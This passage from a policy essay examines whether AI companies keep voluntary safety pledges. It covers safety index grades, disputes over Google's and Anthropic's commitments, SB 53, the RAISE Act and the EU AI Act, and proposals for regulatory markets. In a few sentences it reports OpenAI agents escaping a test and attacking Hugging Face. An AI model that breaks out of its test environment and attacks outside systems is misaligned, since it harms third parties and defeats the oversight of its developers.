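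The Seoul promise is easier to check because it required companies to publish a safety framework. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, 12 had done so by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development, although defining intolerable risk was part of the Seoul promise. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard that the companies had never accepted, and a review of written policies can't show whether staff follow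 them.

For the Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was "existential safety," which concerns plans for keeping superintelligence under human control. Krishan (2026) reports in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that no company scored above a C- in that area.

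These grades are weaker evidence of whether companies kept their promises than they appear to be. A company could keep every pledge and still do badly on existential safety, since none had promised a convincing plan for controlling superintelligence. The experts also depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Fortune (2025) reported that for the previous edition, they used public material and survey answers from only five of the eight companies. The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for binding regulation, and failing grades help its case. The panel is independent, but the institute's staff led the evidence-gathering.

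The institute hopes that public grading will embarrass companies into raising their standards. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so if the grades do put pressure on companies, not all of them respond to it.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems crossed set danger thresholds. Anyone can check the conclusion by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies, so it depends much less on the graders' opinions or the publisher's politics.

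### Two disputed cases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card, a developer's report of a model's test results and limits. Paying subscribers got access immediately and free users within days. Google published a six-page card on April 16. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, criticized it as meager, and Google added more detail later that month. In an August open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

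Google replied that the March version was experimental and that it had always planned to publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It also told Time magazine that it was honoring the Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The dispute depends largely on what counts as a release. In 2023 Google had promised to publish reports for all "new significant model public releases," and a flagship model that anyone can open in an app fits those words well. But nobody showed that Google had skipped its safety tests. The fairest reading is that Google ran the tests but published the report after it would have been most useful to the public, and no one had the authority to decide whether that delay broke the promise.

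The second case involves a more demanding commitment. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Sabina Nong, who led the Index's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that Anthropic had once promised to pause on its own but would now consider pausing only if its competitors did too. She said OpenAI had attached similar conditions to its promise, while Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs.

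Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, a roadmap of safety goals, and outside review in some cases. The company had always reserved the right to amend its policy, so strictly speaking the change did not violate it.

The argument about competitors may well be correct, but it is also almost exactly what critics of ethics washing predicted. A commitment to pause is worth something only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and the competition that makes pausing harmful already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and took credit for it.

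Anthropic did keep another costly commitment that same month. Krishan reports that it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. Its remaining limits, which rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, are narrower than they used to be. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Anthropic had earlier banned all military uses. Still, the episode shows that a company will sometimes give up business to keep its word when no law requires it to. Losing a customer was a smaller sacrifice, though, than a long pause, which could have made Anthropic lose its position at the frontier.

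### What law adds

Three laws now make some of these voluntary commitments legally binding. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, and its strictest rules apply to the most powerful of them.

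| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
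| EU AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025; power to fine their developers since August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the most powerful models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 would have made a limited difference in both disputed cases. A developer must now publish its report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, so a three-week delay would normally be illegal. But the act exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company in Google's position could try to argue that an "experimental" version qualifies. Anthropic could still remove its promise to pause, but it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Until it published them, it could be fined for violating the old framework. California therefore makes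 companies keep their current promises but doesn't require strict ones. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for companies of this size.

The EU law goes further. It lets the European Commission judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, demand documents, restrict a model and impose fines large enough to matter even to Google. It also requires developers of the most powerful models to secure the model weights, the weakest area in Wang and colleagues' study. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the law.

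There is little enforcement to judge so far. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months, and the RAISE Act has yet to take effect. The first public accusation under California's law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread an ambiguous passage. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under California's law, so the Midas Project could not sue.

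In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud law. The suit also invokes SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), California in September became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, while the White House accord leaves such standards undefined.

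These laws are some evidence against the claim that voluntary pledges delay legislation, because California and the EU built on safety frameworks that companies had first written for themselves. The NIH similarly turned the biologists' recommendations into conditions for grants. This supports Bietti more than the harsher critics. The critics have a better case in Washington. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap in place of a federal law, which Trump opposes, although according to the accord's text it may make sense to write its steps into law "over time."

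Yet the strongest action any American authority has taken against a frontier developer came from the federal government, without a new law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that officials worried about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic restored access on July 1. No federal statute requires a license to release an AI model, but export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers and governments, can apply because an online service with customers around the world is a kind of export.

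The episode shows that the government can stop an AI product within days even though it doesn't fund frontier AI research, which answers one doubt about whether AI can be governed as recombinant DNA was. One serious drawback of this method is that Anthropic had no published safety standard to meet before release, whereas developers could read the NIH guidelines or SB 53 in advance and learn what they had to do. Other companies noticed the government's power. OpenAI agreed when officials asked it to limit the first preview of its next model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners while they assessed it. The public had to wait until July 9.

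## Who wants binding law, who opposes it, and is there a middle course?

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September. Both companies had asked for less than this in earlier years.

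### How OpenAI changed its position twice

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for binding law. He proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licenses of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits.

Two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead to require government approval before companies released powerful models. He wanted one light federal framework instead of separate rules in fifty states. That March, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, submitted written proposals to the White House that opened with President Trump's policy of enhancing "America's global dominance." Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described the same turn at the top AI companies, which had gone from begging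 for regulation to talking about growth and beating China. The change probably came from the arrival of a president who disliked AI regulation, and probably not from a lower estimate of the danger, since the models had become more capable in the meantime.

The second reversal came on September 9, 2026, when OpenAI called for binding national safety rules, a change Euronews described as a "U-turn" (*OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026). Some of OpenAI's agents had already gone rogue, as Shah noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI systems that speed up AI research demand "more than voluntary commitments." He asked for common testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident-reporting rules, but only for the handful of laboratories that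 build the most capable systems. He conceded that these laboratories now "largely set their own rules." *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said the following week that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

Lehane lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI has supported, but does not mention two criticisms. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, accused the company of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 while legislators were still debating it (Fortune, 2026). Critics also objected when Leading the Future, a political committee that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund, campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

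In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Brockman and Altman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also propose two principles for limiting it. Downes (2026) quotes both in a commentary with the same title. The first calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Brockman and Altman propose to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Downes thinks their proposal amounts to saying "there are no limits." That seems too harsh, because a limit that rises only after a developer proves its safeguards could hold a company back for years. But that depends on who judges the proof, and neither principle names a judge. Altman had named one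 in 2023, a licensing agency.

### How Anthropic came to ask for a law

At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Dario Amodei described companies' voluntary safety policies as a prototype for regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay of June 2026, explains why he did not ask for more at the time. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, he wrote, and in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. So Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, hoping the evidence would later help legislators write more precise rules.

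He thinks that time has come, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he says, showed that AI now matters to national security. He compares frontier models to airplanes. He would require a qualified third party to test each model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favoritism.

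In September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the system. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and Karpf thinks each of its proposals would benefit the company. He focuses on the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and evaluators on equal pay would depend on people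 invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before its collapse.

His account of the evaluators is persuasive. He is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since the June essay had asked that the government be able to block releases. But better evidence for his claim came a month later, on October 16, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or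 a model that evaded its developer's controls.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but left other state laws, such as those on child safety, in place. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, does much the same. Anthropic's draft differed in what it offered in return. The Commerce Department could have stopped a model only by persuading a federal court, which would have given no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have had to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer. The department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules.

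This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's request in June for a "rigorous" federal law. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from an administration that had already targeted it, which would explain why the draft restrained the government so heavily. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

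In November, Amodei (2026) outlined five elements for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors without people), and control over the pace of frontier AI. Requiring embedded evaluators by law answers part of Karpf's objection. Amodei still considers halting development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

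### The case against binding law

Two of the best-known opponents of regulating AI models took part in their field's earlier attempts to govern itself. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–09, and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Both want governments to regulate what people do with AI, but not research or general-purpose models.

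LeCun objects mainly that legislators are acting before anyone knows what the dangerous systems will look like. He compared them to people in 1925 demanding safety rules for jets that could carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean. Rules written then would have been designed for the wrong aircraft, and engineers would still have had to obey them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, adds that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety already cover many harms from AI.

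Amodei accepted much of this argument until 2026. He now replies that the risks have become concrete enough to test for. Waiting is also risky because by the time people understand a technology's effects, it may be too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. LeCun's argument is strongest against detailed statutes that only a legislature can change. A law that lets an agency revise its technical standards could adapt to new evidence as the NIH guidelines did, but Anthropic's October draft would have prevented this.

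The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen suspects the motives of companies that ask for rules. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, the Baptists are safety campaigners and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a cartel protected by regulations that start-ups can't afford to follow. Ng has accused large companies of spreading fear of human extinction to bring about regulation that would burden their open-source competitors.

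Legislators can respond by exempting small firms, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely do. OpenAI wants federal law to exempt start-ups too. Such exemptions address the cost of compliance but not the bootleggers' influence over the text. The October draft let companies pay their own evaluators, who would face no licensing requirements. Andreessen sees such behavior as a reason to have no law, whereas Karpf concludes that companies should be kept from writing it.

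Open-source developers have a more specific grievance, because once they publish a model's weights, anyone can alter the model and they can't recall it. In 2024 Ng argued against SB 1047, a California bill that would have held developers of the largest models responsible for precautions against catastrophic harm. He said that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. LeCun warned that the bill would stop companies from releasing open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

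But a motor doesn't let an unskilled buyer build the rest of the bomb, whereas a model might supply most of the expertise for a cyberattack. And if nobody can recall a published model, the last chance to find a dangerous ability is before publication, while the developer still controls the model. A fair law would therefore require tests before release and limit developers' liability for what strangers do later. Lehane points out that most open models don't compete at the frontier, so such a law would affect few of them today. He also expects open models from around the world to keep approaching the present frontier, and an American law can't stop foreign developers from publishing theirs.

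Foreign competition is central to Andreessen's case. He wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk was that China would win global dominance in AI, and he later argued that any slowdown would cost lives that AI could have saved. Amodei shares the fear of Chinese dominance, but he wants export controls to keep advanced chips from China while the two governments coordinate on safety, and he welcomed their agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. China has had binding rules for public chatbots since 2023, so the United States would not be restricting itself alone if it passed its own law. On the lives lost to delay, Amodei wants regulators to approve AI-designed drugs faster, even as they become stricter with AI itself. Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on how well the export controls work, which none of these arguments establishes.

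Finally, the state may abuse its power. The Cato Institute has warned that officials who can regulate AI models can also use pressure to influence what the models tell people. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic strengthens this argument, but it also shows that the lack of an AI statute does not protect developers. A narrow law with written criteria and a right of appeal would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had that June. It is hard to protect developers without making a dangerous model almost impossible to stop, and critics think Anthropic's draft failed to do so.

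### Regulatory markets

Many of these objections are about government officials who lack technical knowledge, move slowly or favor their friends. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system that would require less of officials. They developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice.

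Suppose a government decides that a model may help with at most 10 out of 10,000 test requests for serious cyberattacks. Two private regulators, Beacon and Harbor, receive licenses after showing that their methods can meet this target. Beacon charges $4 million a year and spends six weeks testing each model by hand. Harbor charges $2.5 million a year and uses software that monitors the model continuously. A developer must hire one of them and picks Harbor because it is cheaper and doesn't delay the release.

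The government then runs its own tests on models that each regulator oversees. If the developer's model helps with 6 requests out of 10,000, Harbor has found a cheaper way to reach the same result, and Beacon has to improve or lose customers. If the model helps with 40, four times the limit, the government can fine Harbor or revoke its license, and the developer has to hire Beacon. Officials have to choose the right target and measure it honestly, but they don't have to decide whether human testers or monitoring software work better. Choosing and measuring a target is much easier for requests in a test than for a danger such as loss of control, where a single failure may be too many.

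The obvious weakness is that companies choose and pay their own supervisors. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities could shop among credit rating agencies for the most generous grade. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a license to deter private regulators from competing this way. Anthropic's draft kept the private evaluators but let them certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Even licensed regulators could escape proper oversight. If one regulator oversees most of the industry, the government may not dare to close it, and the officials who inspect it may hope to work there.

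Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han tested the idea in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when players copy whichever earn the most. Companies in the model can be careful or reckless, and private regulators can invest in good detection or save the money. The researchers found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly. For example, if good detection costs $1 million more per company and catches an extra half of the reckless ones, a $10 million bounty covers the cost only while more than one company in five is reckless. Once the share of reckless companies falls below that, regulators stop investing, and recklessness becomes profitable again.

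Bova and his colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. This gives a regulator a reason to stay alert even when most companies are careful. But the government needs its own skilled testers to discover what the regulator missed, so a regulatory market reduces the need for public expertise less than its supporters might hope. The result also comes from a simplified model, since nobody has yet run such a market for AI.

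California came closest to creating a middle course with SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names an organization called Fathom as the bill's source. Under an early version, private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification could have helped protect developers in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but on August 24, 2026, legislators removed the commission and the instruction to set minimum standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the changes but still called the bill premature.

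Newsom signed what remained of the bill on September 9. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how it will approve "independent verification organizations" and when it will suspend them. These organizations may take money from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. An audit can be used as evidence in a lawsuit, but it doesn't decide the case. No developer has to hire a verifier, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework."

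SB 813 therefore has the licensing part of a regulatory market without the outcome targets or the duty to buy oversight. Illinois has gone further toward such a duty. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law signed there in July requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. A state that combined the two laws would have most elements of the system that Hadfield and Clark described, but would still have to decide how safe a model must be.

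### What the public wants

Americans favor rules for AI by large margins, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, and 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

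Support for regulation looks weaker when a question mentions that the government might go too far. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In the results, published in April 2025, 58% said "not far enough," 21% said "too far," and the rest were unsure. The survey also found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Many people who want stricter rules evidently doubt that the government can write good ones.

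That doubt depends partly on who is in power. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, with Trump in office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. But people who distrust the government don't necessarily support self-regulation. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety and let people choose more than one answer, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government, and 37% the companies that build the systems.
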